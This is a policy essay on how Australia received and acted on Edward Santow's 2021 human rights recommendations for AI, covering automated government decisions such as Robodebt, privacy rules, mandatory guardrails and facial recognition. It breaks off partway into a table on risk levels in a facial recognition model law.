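# Edward Santow's human rights agenda for AI in Australia: reception, influence and criticism

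## Santow's 2021 recommendations and the first responses

Edward Santow led a three-year project on human rights and new technology as Australia's Human Rights Commissioner, a post he held until 2021. The project's 38 recommendations on artificial intelligence and accessible technology appeared in Farthing, Howell and colleagues (2021), *Human Rights and Technology Final Report* (the Final Report). Santow is one of its six authors. He later moved to the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney.

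The Australian Human Rights Commission (the Commission), which published the Final Report, is an independent statutory body that can recommend laws but cannot make them. The report's recommendations were not binding, so their effect depended on whether ministers, departments, regulators and companies adopted them.

Critics of the agenda tend to say either that it asked too much of organisations that use AI or that it covered too little. The Commission itself chose some of the limits on its scope. Farthing and colleagues listed social media's effect on democracy, autonomous weapons and the future of work as pressing human rights issues, but set them aside to concentrate on the use of AI to make decisions about people and on access to digital communication technology for people with disability.

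### The project and its method

The Australian Human Rights Commission held two national rounds of public consultation, with roundtables, written submissions and interviews. In December 2019 it published a discussion paper with draft proposals. SBS's *Why Australia's peak human rights body is worried about artificial intelligence* reported that these already included a moratorium on certain uses of AI. Santow sent the final report to the Attorney-General on 1 March 2021, who tabled it in Parliament in May. According to the Commission's annual report for 2020–21, 14 launch webinars reached well over 1,000 people.

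Twelve outside experts from law, science and technology reviewed the work. Four major partners contributed expertise and some money or services: the Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills, the legal publisher LexisNexis and the University of Technology Sydney. The Commission took sole responsibility for the views in the Final Report. But the partnerships are relevant to assessing the reception, because Herbert Smith Freehills later commented on the recommendations and the university later employed Santow.

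What the Commission calls a human rights approach means judging and governing technology by the standards of international human rights law, with legal accountability for breaches. Farthing and colleagues broke it into five principles under the acronym PANEL:

- Participation: the people whom a technology affects have a say in decisions about it.
- Accountability: someone monitors compliance, and there are ways to enforce rights.
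- Non-discrimination and equality: anti-discrimination principles apply to new technology, with particular regard to vulnerable people.
- Empowerment: people understand how technology affects them and can reach a review process or a remedy.
- Legality: the law recognises rights as enforceable when new technology is in use.

Santow's recommendations differ most from the Australian Government's 2019 AI Ethics Principles on accountability and legality. The eight principles cover much of the same ground, and one calls for respect for human rights, but they are voluntary. Under the contestability principle, people should have a timely process to challenge an AI system that significantly affects them, but a company or agency that offers no such process breaks no rule. Recommendation 8 of the Final Report would let a person take an AI-informed government decision to merits review, in which a tribunal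 reconsiders the decision and can substitute its own. Farthing and colleagues held that ethical frameworks can complement enforceable rights but cannot replace them.

A human rights approach to AI is difficult to put into practice in Australia, which has agreed to seven core human rights treaties but has no federal human rights act that would let people enforce them generally. The Commission was still asking for such an act in March 2023. Without one, the approach needed a series of separate statutes and amendments, which helps explain why so many of the recommendations are for legislation.

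### The 38 recommendations

The Final Report has four parts of very unequal size. Part A contains only recommendation 1, which was to make a planned Digital Australia Strategy the national strategy for new technologies, with human rights at its centre.

Part B contains recommendations 2 to 21, which concern AI. It focuses on AI-informed decisions, which are decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on a person in which AI was materially used. Examples could include a bank's refusal of a loan or an agency's decision to stop a welfare payment. The Commission wanted government agencies to be required to complete a human rights impact assessment before adopting a system for making such decisions. The assessment would examine how the system could affect people's rights and how the agency would prevent harm. The Commission also wanted the people affected to receive notice, reasons they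 could test, and access to merits review. It asked less of business, recommending that impact assessments be encouraged rather than required, but it did seek laws on notice and legal liability. The other recommendations in Part B cover standards, procurement, discrimination, facial recognition and privacy.

Part C of the Final Report (recommendations 22 and 23) proposes an AI Safety Commissioner, an independent office to advise government, regulators and business on AI and human rights. Part D (recommendations 24 to 38) covers accessible technology for people with disability. It contains fifteen of the 38 recommendations, which is easy to miss in commentary that treats the report as a document about AI.

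The recommendations, as listed by Farthing and colleagues, mix hard law with much softer measures. The Commission explicitly called for new or amended legislation in nine of the twenty recommendations in Part B. A tenth would change procurement "law, policy and guidance". Most of the others are for guidance, research, an audit or a taskforce. Seven recommendations outside Part C also mention the proposed AI Safety Commissioner, usually as the body that would write the guidance or lead the work. In most of those seven, the Commission allowed for another suitable body, so the package could have gone ahead without the new office, but another body would have had to do the work.

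### First responses

Companies, professional bodies and advocacy groups gave their views before the Final Report, in submissions on the 2019 discussion paper. Farthing and colleagues recorded overwhelming support for a national strategy, citing submissions from Microsoft, the Commonwealth Bank, PwC, the Law Council of Australia, Digital Rights Watch and Access Now, among many others. Supporters gave different reasons. The software company SAS Institute Australia wanted investment and a robust regulatory framework that would help Australia compete. Element AI, a North American technology company, suggested public spending programs to build transparency and accountability into AI in key sectors. The Australian Industry Group, an employers' association, asked for better coordination between the agencies already working on new technology.

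Academics also took part. The Allens Hub for Technology, Law and Innovation at the University of New South Wales wanted legal and technical experts to help adjust existing rules, including by removing those that no longer justified their cost. The Australian Council of Learned Academies backed a strategy to pursue major opportunities while treating the social, ethical and legal challenges as core concerns.

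This agreement is weak evidence of support for the rest of the package. A company can support a national strategy without accepting any new duty, and nearly everyone who wrote in could expect the strategy to contain something they liked. The harder question was who would enforce the rules. The Public Interest Advocacy Centre, a legal and policy organisation, went further than most in its *Australian Human Rights Commission Human Rights and Technology Discussion Paper*, calling for a well-funded independent body to replace industry self-regulation with enforceable rules. The paper focused on people with disability and people experiencing homelessness, and warned that AI-informed decisions could harm people sleeping rough, including by breaching their privacy.

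Commercial law firms explaining the Final Report to their clients disagreed about how demanding it was. Gilbert + Tobin called the recommendations "reasonably moderate" compared with some of the regulation of digital platforms under discussion overseas. It noted that the Commission had declined to propose a general law on algorithms, or a right for customers to have a human review every AI-informed business decision. It objected most strongly to the remit of the AI Safety Commissioner. Herbert Smith Freehills' *Australia's human rights recommendations for AI* called the 38 recommendations "ambitious" and described them as part of an Australian trend towards new legal obligations on automated technology. That firm had been a project partner and had lent the Commission a member of staff, so it was not a disinterested observer.

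A third firm, Corrs Chambers Westgarth, hosted a webinar with Santow. The summary in North, *Unpacking the Australian Human Rights Commission's recommendations for AI regulation*, presented the reforms as a way to stop the law treating AI-informed decisions differently from human ones. On that reading, a business that already met its obligations when staff made the decisions would have less to fear from the reforms.

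"Moderate" and "ambitious" can both be fair descriptions, because the firms used different standards. But the Commission's own presentation caused some of the confusion. The Australian Human Rights Commission's launch statement, *Australians deserve tech that protects their rights*, called for "far-reaching changes". In Sadler, *HRC calls for an AI Safety Commissioner*, a news story on the tabling, Santow said he was recommending a moratorium on the use of "black box" AI, whose workings are too opaque to explain, in corporate and government decisions. The executive summary also refers to legislation to prohibit such systems outside government.

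The launch coverage made the agenda sound stricter on business than its numbered recommendations were. The only moratorium, in recommendation 20, applies to facial recognition and other biometric technology in high-risk decisions. Recommendation 5 would stop the Australian Government making decisions it could not explain. Recommendation 13 would let a court or regulator draw an adverse inference against a company whose opaque technology prevented it from producing information it had been ordered to provide.

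In its annual report, the Australian Human Rights Commission described the recommendations as "consensus-driven, expertly informed, and achievable". "Consensus-driven" is too strong for the package as a whole. Participants in the consultation broadly agreed that Australia needed a strategy, but PIAC wanted firmer enforcement than much of the package offered, and Gilbert + Tobin wanted an AI body that would promote innovation as well as guard against harm.

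### Whether the government replied

The political signals in 2021 were ambiguous. In his foreword Santow cited Prime Minister Scott Morrison's remark that the rules of the real world should also apply online. Morrison had said this in December 2019, when the government announced its response to an inquiry into digital platforms, and he was not endorsing the Commission's proposals. The Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade had been a partner in the project, and the Digital Transformation Agency had given it what Santow called significant support, but this help did not commit ministers to the results.

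The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet summarised the Final Report in *Positioning Australia as a leader in digital economy regulation* (2022), a consultation paper on automated decisions and AI with comments due by April 2022. The report was one of nine earlier reviews, guides and policies that the paper summarised. The summary covers the main proposals in Parts B and C accurately enough but leaves out Part D. It does not accept or reject any of the proposals, and it is not a government response to the report. The ten questions at the end of the paper show the department's priorities. Most are about barriers to the use of AI, regulatory overlap and ways to increase adoption, and only a few are about new safeguards, harm to vulnerable groups or uses for which AI is unsuitable.

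In March 2023, almost two years after the tabling, Biometric Update's *Australian commission calls for human rights law to curb AI bias* stated that the Final Report had yet to receive a formal government response. Whether the government gave one after that date is unclear. If it did, the Commission's later publications suggest that the response changed little. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *The Need for Human Rights-centred Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a submission to the industry department, again devotes whole sections to the AI Safety Commissioner, the right to reasons, facial recognition and human rights impact assessments. Its *Adopting AI in Australia* (2024), addressed to a Senate committee, again asks for an independent AI Commissioner.

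*Human rights and technology* (2025), the Australian Human Rights Commission's web page for the Final Report, mentions no government response. Neither does the Commission's *Technology* (2026), a fact sheet from April that lists implementing the recommendations as a priority for the government. These omissions do not prove that the government never responded, but it would be odd for the Commission to leave out a response that accepted its main proposals.

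### Recommendation 1 and the test for influence

Without a formal reply, the only way to find out what happened to the agenda is to compare each recommendation with later law and policy. A recommendation is *adopted* if later policy contains what the Commission asked for, *partly matched* if it contains some of it or a weaker version, and *not adopted* otherwise. These labels describe only what the later policy contains, not why the government chose it.

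Traceable influence requires a documented link from Santow's work to the later policy, such as a citation, an advisory role or borrowed wording. Without this test, Santow could easily be credited with reforms that had other causes. Borrowed wording counts only when it is distinctive to Santow's work. For example, the discussion paper for the review of the Privacy Act, Australia's main privacy law, asked whether organisations should be more open about automated decisions with a "legal, or similarly significant effect" on a person's rights. Recommendation 10 of the Final Report uses almost the same phrase. But Farthing and colleagues noted that the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation uses it too, and the privacy review grew out of the government's response to the competition regulator's inquiry into digital platforms. The review could therefore have taken the phrase from the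 European regulation rather than from the Commission.

Some citations are stronger evidence of influence than others. The 2022 consultation paper names the Final Report and describes its proposals, which shows that officials had read the recommendations and presented them to potential respondents, but not that the recommendations led to any later law.

In Recommendation 1, the Commission asked for the Digital Australia Strategy to include regulation that upholds human rights, a plan for public education on the subject, funding for responsible innovation, and an AI Safety Commissioner. A taskforce in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet was still writing the strategy when the Commission finished its work. The recommendation ran into trouble almost at once. On 6 May 2021, the month the Commission's report was tabled, the government announced a Digital Economy Strategy with almost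 $1.2 billion in funding, according to Liberal Party NSW's *A modern digital economy to secure Australia's future* (2021). This was probably the planned strategy under a new name, since it came from the same department and had the same aim the taskforce had been given, a "leading digital economy and society by 2030".

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Digital Economy Strategy 2030* (2021) covers regulation, training and investment, and lists human rights among the values that guide Australia's technology diplomacy, but its purpose is economic. Its headline measures of success include putting all government services online and having 95 per cent of small and medium businesses use e-commerce tools. Training money goes to digital skills and to scholarships in fields such as AI and quantum computing, whereas the Commission had asked for human rights education. The list of key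 budget initiatives does not include an AI Safety Commissioner.

Australia partly matched Recommendation 1 by adopting a national digital strategy, but did not build it around human rights. The strategy shows no sign of influence from the recommendation, because the taskforce was at work before the Final Report became public and the two overlap only in general headings that almost any digital strategy would have. A National AI Plan followed in 2025, and the Australian Human Rights Commission was still calling for a national strategy on emerging technologies in April 2026.

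### Accessible technology

The fifteen recommendations in Part D rest on the argument that access to technology is an "enabling right". A person who cannot use a website, a payment terminal or a video service may also lose access to work, public services and news. The pandemic made this more urgent, because social distancing moved much of daily life online.

Recommendation 24 is legally the most far-reaching of them. The Attorney-General would write a Digital Communication Technology Standard under section 31 of the Disability Discrimination Act 1992. The Act prohibits discrimination in general terms, and a standard made under it can specify what organisations must do in a particular field. Gilbert + Tobin gave cash machines and EFTPOS payment terminals as examples of what this standard might cover.

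Recommendation 25 would use government purchasing to promote accessible technology. Every level of government would use technology that meets recognised accessibility standards, mainly the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG 2.1), and agencies would report publicly each year on their compliance. Governments would also favour suppliers that apply the standards in their own activities.

Farthing and colleagues proposed that free-to-air television services, and the main channels of subscription services, carry at least 14 hours a week of audio description, a spoken account of what is happening on screen for people with low vision. The minimum would later rise to 21 hours a week. Free-to-air broadcasters would caption everything on their primary and secondary channels within five years. Broadcasters would also have to keep Auslan (Australian sign language) interpreters visible on screen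 during emergency announcements. Separate legislation would set minimum requirements for streaming services and social media.

Cost was the other barrier. Under recommendation 33, NBN Co, the government-owned company that runs the national broadband network, would offer a concessional rate to financially vulnerable people with disability. The National Disability Insurance Agency would review its funding rules to help more people get internet plans, computers and phones. The last four recommendations deal mainly with training, including compulsory professional education in designing technology with human rights in mind.

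These proposals drew less attention than the ones on AI. Gilbert + Tobin listed the main ones at the end of its commentary without assessing them. The 2022 consultation paper did not address them, although it acknowledged that some automated government systems may be unsuitable for people with disability. The Commission had directed the proposals to the Attorney-General, the broadcasting regulator, NBN Co, Standards Australia, universities and professional bodies, among others, so even a full reply from the federal government would not have settled them all.

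Several of the fifteen recommendations would be easy to check, because they concern whether a disability standard exists or whether a broadcaster meets a weekly quota. But the Commission's April 2026 request covers the Final Report as a whole and does not list which of the fifteen remain undone, so it is not enough to classify any of them as adopted, partly matched or not adopted.

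## Automated decisions: duties on government and business

In recommendations 2 to 18, the Commission asked for stricter rules on government than on business. The duties on government cover administrative decisions, such as refusing a visa or recovering a welfare debt. Officials need legal authority to make these decisions and often have to give reasons for them, while a company usually doesn't have to explain why it turned a customer down.

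### What the Commission asked for

The human rights impact assessment in recommendation 2 would include public consultation. Farthing and colleagues listed four things for the agency to check: whether the system complied with Australia's human rights obligations, whether it would automate an official's discretion, whether people could review its decisions, and whether legislation authorised it. Recommendation 3 would require the agency to tell people when it had materially used AI in a decision about them, and how to challenge the result. Recommendation 4 was for an audit of all current and proposed systems.

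Recommendations 5 to 7 concern the reasons given for decisions. Where a person already had a right to written reasons, the agency would also have to supply, on request, a technical explanation that an outside expert could check. The Australian Human Rights Commission gave as a model a consumer law case against the travel site Trivago, in which four computer scientists explained to the Federal Court how the company's algorithm produced its recommendations.

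In Recommendation 6, the Commission also proposed that legislation state that an automated decision is still a decision for the right to reasons. *Pintarich*, a 2018 tax case, had left this in doubt. A majority of the Full Federal Court held that a letter an official had generated with a computer program was not a reviewable decision, partly because a decision requires a mental process. Recommendation 8 would extend merits review to AI-informed government decisions that lacked it.

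Businesses would have to notify people too (recommendation 10). Recommendation 11 would create a legal presumption that the company responsible for a decision is liable for it, however it was made, unless there were strong legal reasons to place liability elsewhere. Gilbert + Tobin thought this was probably the most interesting proposal, but pointed out that the Commission had not explained how a court would divide liability between a developer and a user. Under recommendation 13, a court could draw an adverse inference against a lender accused of discrimination, for example, if the lender's model was too opaque for it to supply evidence the court had ordered. The Commission left impact assessments voluntary for companies (recommendation 9) because it found no compelling case for making them compulsory.

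### What consultation changed

The 2019 discussion paper was tougher on business than the Australian Human Rights Commission's 2021 conclusions. Gilbert + Tobin summarised the paper's proposal on explanations at the time, and the Commission set out the other original proposals alongside its conclusions.

| Subject | 2019 discussion paper | 2021 Final Report |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations | People could demand a plain and a technical explanation of an AI-informed decision | Existing rights to reasons would cover AI; no general new right against business |
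| Opaque systems | A ban on AI-informed decisions without a reasonable explanation | A ban for government only |
| Failure to explain | Asked whether the law should presume the decision unlawful | Adverse inference if a company cannot comply with an order to produce information |
| Liability | Presumed to rest with whoever deploys the system | Presumed to rest with whoever is responsible for the decision |
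| Human review | Asked whether reform was needed | Merits review of government decisions; guidance for business |

Amazon Web Services, Telstra and the Australian Academy of Science warned that a duty to give reasonable explanations could inhibit innovation. Others argued that explanations would be expensive for small firms, or would reveal personal data and trade secrets. The Commission accepted that business faced "genuine commercial and technical obstacles", but did not accept technical difficulty as an excuse for government.

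Consultation weakened some of the Commission's proposals, but not all. Most respondents wanted an explicit human rights assessment of government systems, while some favoured a cost-benefit analysis, and the Commission sided with the majority. The Commission had posed merits review as an open question, and after consultation it recommended legislation.

The Commission rejected a general AI statute because it considered the uses of AI too varied for one set of legal principles and the term "AI" too imprecise for clear drafting. It also argued that how a technology is used affects people more than the technology itself. It made an exception for especially dangerous uses such as facial recognition.

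The Commission also declined to recommend a right to human review of private-sector decisions. Business has no equivalent of the administrative review system, and courts can already hear claims such as unlawful discrimination. The Commission added that AI can make some decisions at least as accurately as people, so no single form of review would suit every case. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation provides for human intervention in some automated decisions. The Commission said its view might change.

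The Commission wrote that it would be "problematic" to create legal duties according to whether a decision involved AI, yet the notice duties in recommendations 3 and 10 depend on that distinction. The UNSW Allens Hub objected that the term "AI-informed" would not necessarily cover all automated or data-driven decisions. The Commission's broad description of AI includes simple automation, but a narrower legal definition could leave out a system that just applies a formula.

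### Testing the recommendations on Robodebt

Robodebt, one such system, compared the income that welfare recipients had reported with tax records, then used averages to calculate supposed overpayments. If someone earned $26,000 in six months of work and then spent six months on benefits with no earnings, the system spread that income over the year's 26 fortnights, at $1,000 each. The person had correctly reported no income while on benefits, but the average made it look as though they had hidden $1,000 every fortnight, and they had to prove otherwise.

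Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, counted 794,000 false debts raised against 526,000 people. The cost of repayments, cancelled debts and settlements reached $2.4 billion after a further settlement in 2025. The central legal fault was that an average is not evidence of what a person earned in any particular fortnight.

Recommendation 2 would have had the best chance of stopping the scheme before it began. A check for legal authority should have exposed the legal problem, and consultation with welfare recipients would have shown how irregular their incomes were. Carney notes that the departments already held data that contradicted the assumption of steady earnings. But the agency would have been assessing its own plan, with no outside body to veto it. The Royal Commission into the scheme found that officials had received legal advice in 2014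 that averaging was inconsistent with the law. Officials willing to proceed despite that advice could also have written a favourable impact assessment.

An audit under recommendation 4 could have caught the fault later if the auditor had checked whether the debts were lawful as well as whether the software worked. Recommendation 6 would have helped people who asked for reasons, because the agency would have had to identify its evidence, and in many cases its only evidence was the average.

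The other recommendations would have done less. Telling people that a computer was involved would not have revealed the error. Guidance on giving reasons might have produced clearer letters, which the Commonwealth Ombudsman had asked for in 2017. The ban on unexplainable decisions would not have applied, because the arithmetic was easy to explain.

Merits review already existed for welfare debts. Carney, a law professor who was then also a tribunal member, ruled against Robodebt debts in 2017. The department did not appeal, but it kept the scheme running. Merits review could correct only one debt at a time, which was inadequate for a system producing hundreds of thousands.

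### The promised law on government decisions

The Royal Commission reported in July 2023. It recommended that the government "consider" a consistent legal framework for automation in government services (recommendation 17.1), according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. It also sought a new or expanded body to monitor and audit automated decisions (17.2). According to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*, the recommendations included a clear path to review, plain-language information on departmental websites, and access for independent experts to business rules and algorithms.

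These ideas resemble recommendations 3, 4 and 8 of the Final Report, but the similarity cannot be traced to the report's influence because older sources covered similar ground. *Use of automated decision-making by government*, a later consultation paper from the Attorney-General's Department, lists in its references a 2004 report by the Administrative Review Council, a government advisory body, on automated decisions.

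The government accepted both recommendations, but accepting a recommendation to "consider" a law did not oblige it to introduce one. At the same time, it named Santow to a new board to advise on future changes to the welfare system. This gave him a documented advisory role, but the Royal Commission had already made its recommendations, so the role could not have influenced them.

Public consultation ran from November 2024 to January 2025 and drew more than 40 submissions, according to the Attorney-General's Department. The Human Technology Institute's *HTI submission Use of ADM by Government* (2025) argued that law reform was necessary to make automated systems effective, lawful and accountable. The Australian Information Industry Association's *Submission on Use of Automated Decision-Making by Government Consultation Paper* (2025) called the consultation "a critical chance" to address the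 Royal Commission's two recommendations, so industry was not united against Santow. Brookes reported in *Govt urged to act on automated decision-making reform* that experts found the government's plan needed more groundwork and ambition.

In August 2025 the Attorney-General's Department was still considering whether to develop a framework for automated decision-making (ADM) in federal agencies. In July 2026 the government made this one of its AI safety priorities and put the Attorney-General in charge, according to Pollock's *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (2026). On 7 September the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a private member's bill, separate from the legislation the government had promised. According to Chaney's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), the framework recommended in 2023 "still doesn't exist". The Medical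 Republic's *No more Robodebt* reports that the bill would require transparency, human oversight and review rights across federal agencies.

Some protections have arrived by other routes. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) tells officials preparing legislation that a system making administrative decisions needs express legal authority. The note also says that Senate committees check whether a bill would automate discretionary decisions. A government AI policy that took effect in December 2025 introduced impact assessments for some agency uses of AI. Together these measures partly match recommendation 2, but they lack the human rights test that the Commission wanted in legislation. The rule on legal authority is not evidence of Santow's influence, since the Ombudsman had given similar advice in 2019.

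Recommendations 4, 5, 6 and 8 were not adopted. The closest thing to the recommended audit is a study that the federal information commissioner's office published in January 2026. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the office examined the websites of 23 agencies with authority to automate decisions. Only four disclosed that they automated decisions, and none published a policy on how they did it.

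The government has moved away from Santow's recommendation on human review. Since November 2025, a mandatory tool has classified older people's eligibility for aged care funding, and assessors cannot override it. A Senate inquiry heard that the health department had received 834 requests for internal review. According to a critical opinion piece in The New Daily (2026), even the review tribunal could only order another assessment for some automated decisions, and the system would then decide again. The Senate has passed a bill to restore assessors' judgement, but the lower house had not passed it as of July.

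A 2026 government bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme would let computers make "evaluative determinations", including ones that involve discretion. iTnews reported that Santow objected that the bill would make automated decisions harder to review. The bill also shows a limit of recommendation 2, because Parliament can supply the legal authority that Robodebt lacked without making the automated decision fairer.

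### The privacy rule that starts on 10 December 2026

From 10 December 2026, a 2024 amendment to the Privacy Act will require federal agencies and businesses covered by the Act to describe certain automated decisions in their privacy policies. The rule covers decisions that could significantly affect someone's rights or interests, if a computer program uses personal information to make the decision or to do something substantially and directly related to making it. The policy must state the kinds of information used and the kinds of decisions involved.

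The December rule partly matches recommendations 3 and 10. Its wording is better in one respect, because referring to computer programs avoids arguments about whether a simple formula counts as AI. But it does not require individual notice. A person refused a loan would have to find the lender's privacy policy, which still would not explain why the application failed. In 2023 the government also agreed to a right to request meaningful information about how automated decisions are made. That right would be closer to what the Commission wanted, but the December rule does not include it.

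### The mandatory guardrails

The government briefly looked ready to impose stricter duties on business than the Final Report had recommended. In September 2024 the industry department proposed ten mandatory guardrails for developers and users of high-risk AI. They included risk management, testing, human oversight, telling people about AI-enabled decisions, and a process for challenging outcomes. The Commission had wanted business to adopt most of these measures voluntarily, as good practice.

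The department offered three ways to legislate: amend existing laws, pass a framework law to guide those amendments, or create an AI Act for the whole economy. By August 2025 the Commission was advocating an AI Act, four years after rejecting a general AI statute. An Act limited to high-risk uses would avoid the Commission's earlier objection that AI has too many uses for one law, but Parliament would still have to define AI.

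In its National AI Plan of December 2025, the government dropped the guardrails and chose to rely on existing laws and regulators, supported by a new AI Safety Institute. It is unclear whether Santow or his institute had shaped the guardrails. Both the guardrails and the Final Report include notice, human oversight and a way to challenge outcomes, but the European Union's AI Act has similar duties, so the overlap is weak evidence of influence.

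The government did not adopt recommendations 11 and 13, on liability and adverse inferences, or create the taskforce in recommendation 14 or the public register of impact assessments in recommendation 15. Softer measures did somewhat better, with voluntary government guidance on managing AI risk and keeping people in control partly matching recommendations 9 and 17, and model contract clauses for AI purchases partly matching recommendation 16. In 2022 the Commission published guidance on discrimination for insurers, one of the many industries that recommendation 18 was meant to cover. Recommendation 12 was for research centres to prioritise explainable AI, but one of those centres was already working on related questions, so any later research is a poor measure of the Commission's effect.

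### Were the duties too burdensome?

The Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, made the most influential case against new rules. In an interim report in August 2025, it called for a pause on the guardrails until the government had reviewed the gaps in existing law, and treated AI-specific regulation as a last resort. It estimated that AI could add about $116 billion to the economy over a decade. Australia might lose some of that gain if regulation greatly slowed adoption, but the estimate does not show that requiring a notice to loan applicants would slow it.

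Industry had raised more specific objections in 2019 and 2020. The consultancy Capgemini worried about the expense of notification, and the Digital Industry Group, which represents technology companies, warned of "notice fatigue". The Australian Industry Group opposed the liability presumption, and Microsoft thought existing law dealt with the problem. The Australian Human Rights Commission lists Amazon Web Services as both a supporter and an opponent of that presumption, so its lists are a rough guide to opinion. The Commission's summary of these objections contains no dollar estimates.

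The Commission answered that it had limited notification to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and compared the burden with the notices that lenders already give borrowers. The Law Council of Australia accepted that notification could be onerous but supported it anyway. Victoria Legal Aid and the AI Now Institute, a US research group, went further and called for a general right to reasons, to reduce the imbalance of power between companies and the people they make decisions about. The Commission also cited a 2020 survey in which 82 per cent of Australians favoured a right to human review even if it cost the organisation money. The survey is good evidence of public demand, though respondents were not considering a cost to themselves.

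The complaint is strongest against the proposals the Commission had already dropped, such as a general duty to explain every significant private decision, and weak against the final package. The liability presumption mostly restated ordinary law, and the adverse inference would have affected only companies that could not comply with a lawful order. Notification would have imposed a new cost on many firms, but nobody in this debate estimated it.

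The government's reliance on existing law is also closer to the Final Report than the dispute over guardrails suggests. The Commission thought that applying current laws more effectively "should be the first step", but it identified three ways those laws might fail: a person may not know that AI was involved, may not know whom to sue, or may face a company that cannot produce the evidence. The December privacy rule deals with part of the first problem, and the National AI Plan left the other two to general law.

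### Were they too weak?

Other critics thought the proposed duties would achieve too little. The legal scholars Julia Powles and Will Bateman supported the substance of the 2019 proposals on explanations but said they were underdeveloped without clear remedies for breaches. The law professor Kimberlee Weatherall and the computer scientist Tiberio Caetano warned that a technical account of a decision might not help someone challenge it. They also wanted monitoring to continue after a system's launch.

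The lack of a federal Human Rights Act further weakens the remedies. An agency could reach the wrong conclusion in its impact assessment, and nobody would have a general right to sue over it. Solomon and Andersen (2019), writing before the Final Report, argued that missing legal protections had allowed digital rights in Australia to erode, and that the Commission's power lay in "shaming the government".

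A Dutch case shows the difference such a right can make. In 2020 a court in The Hague found that SyRI, a system for detecting welfare fraud, breached the right to private and family life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The claimants challenged the system itself rather than one person's debt. Robodebt also ended after a court case, but on the narrower ground that the government had no proper evidence for the debt.

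The Commission's proposed Human Rights Act would include a right to privacy covering personal data and state surveillance, according to InnovationAus' *National rights law needed to reduce AI risk*. The Commission could conciliate complaints, and courts would interpret other laws consistently with human rights where possible. Because courts would do this only where possible, the interpretive rule alone might not stop an unfair automated system that Parliament had clearly authorised.

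Carney's objection would remain even with such an Act. He argues that reforms since Robodebt have restored ways to correct individual errors while neglecting systemic harm, and he suggests new regulatory bodies and proactive oversight of government systems. The Commission recognised the problem in 2021. It quoted the legal scholar Karen Yeung on the "collective and cumulative impacts" of data-driven technology, and its proposals for public consultation and an audit apply to whole systems. But merits review, reasons and notice all depend on an affected person taking action, and most people with a small debt or a reduced care package will not go to a tribunal.

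## Facial recognition and the right to sue over privacy

People may never find out that a camera has scanned their faces, so a right to reasons or review may be of little use to them. Recommendations 19 and 20 deal with biometric technology, which identifies people by physical characteristics such as their faces.

Recommendation 19 was that the federal, state and territory governments pass laws on this technology that expressly protect human rights. The laws would cover decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and other uses with a high risk to human rights, such as policing. Recommendation 20 was for a moratorium on the same uses until the laws took effect.

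### What the moratorium would have stopped

The Australian Human Rights Commission distinguished two kinds of facial recognition. One-to-one systems compare a face with a single stored picture, as when someone unlocks a phone. One-to-many systems search a database to identify a person, which is harder and more prone to error. But the moratorium would have depended on the consequences of a use, not on the kind of system. People could still have unlocked their phones, and a café could have used a one-to-many system to take payments, but police could not have used one to identify suspects.

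Headlines often obscured these limits. IAPP's *Human Rights Commission urges facial recognition ban* mentioned them only in the body of the story. iTnews' *Human Rights Commission calls for temporary ban on 'high-risk' govt facial recognition* made the proposal sound narrower than it was by specifying government use, although the article listed banking among the high-risk areas. The trade site Biometric Update's *Australian HRC calls for partial facial recognition moratorium, new AI oversight* described the proposal accurately.

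The Commission was not entirely clear about the moratorium's scope either. Recommendation 20 covers high-risk uses whether or not anyone makes a decision about the person, but under the explanation beneath it, the moratorium would apply "only" to decisions affecting legal or similarly significant rights. The recommendation would therefore stop a camera network that follows people through a protest without leading to any arrests, but the network might be allowed under the explanation.

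One of the Commission's main reasons was that facial recognition makes mistakes, more often with women and people with darker skin. It cited trials by London's Metropolitan Police in 2018 and 2019, in which the software produced 42 matches. Operators rejected 16 as not credible, and officers lost four people in the crowd. Of the 22 people they stopped, 14 were the wrong person. The Commission's other main reason was the risk of mass surveillance, which would increase if the software became more accurate, even though it would make fewer mistakes.

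### Support, opposition and calls for a full ban

Supporters of a limited moratorium in the Australian Human Rights Commission's consultation included the digital rights group Access Now, the Castan Centre for Human Rights Law and the Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Legal Service in Queensland. Access Now feared that Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people would be more likely to be misidentified as suspects. Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, the Commonwealth Bank and Herbert Smith Freehills opposed even a limited moratorium because it could cause uncertainty and slow adoption, although the bank and the law firm had also raised concerns about surveillance. KPMG doubted that a moratorium would work when the technology was already in use.

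Industry was divided. Nirovision, an Australian developer of facial recognition technology, said in *Facial recognition and human rights* that it agreed with a temporary ban on high-risk uses.

Some civil society groups overseas thought a moratorium was too weak. AlgorithmWatch's *Open letter*, an international statement, called for a permanent ban on facial recognition and similar technology in publicly accessible spaces. Its signatories argued that a pause to gather evidence would only confirm that these uses were incompatible with human rights. They disagreed with the premise of the Australian proposal, though they were not writing about it, that a good enough law could make some of these uses acceptable. The Commission pointed to benefits such as finding missing people and investigating child exploitation.

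The Commission recorded no police position on the moratorium, but the Australian Federal Police had already tried facial recognition from Clearview AI, a US service with a database of more than three billion images, many copied from social media and other websites. In 2021 the federal Information Commissioner found that Clearview had breached the Privacy Act and that the police should have assessed the privacy impact before using the service.

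In InnovationAus' 2022 news story *Ed Santow leading development of Australian facial recognition model law*, a spokesperson for the Attorney-General's Department said the federal government was unlikely to respond formally to the Final Report because there was "no requirement" to do so.

### The 2022 model law

Santow then worked on the law that recommendation 19 had left for governments to design. In *Facial Recognition Technology*, Davis, Perry and Santow (2022) outlined a model law for anyone who develops or uses the technology in Australia. They called a moratorium like San Francisco's "a limited and blunt instrument" because it could leave many uses unregulated. Their model law would instead permanently prohibit high-risk uses, with exceptions.

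A developer or user would first consider five factors: where the system operates, what it does, how well it performs, whether it contributes to a significant decision, and whether people can freely consent. Each factor is rated moderate, significant or extreme. The highest rating normally sets the risk level for the whole system, although the developer or user can argue for a lower one.

| Risk level | Example | Main requirements |
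|---|---|---|
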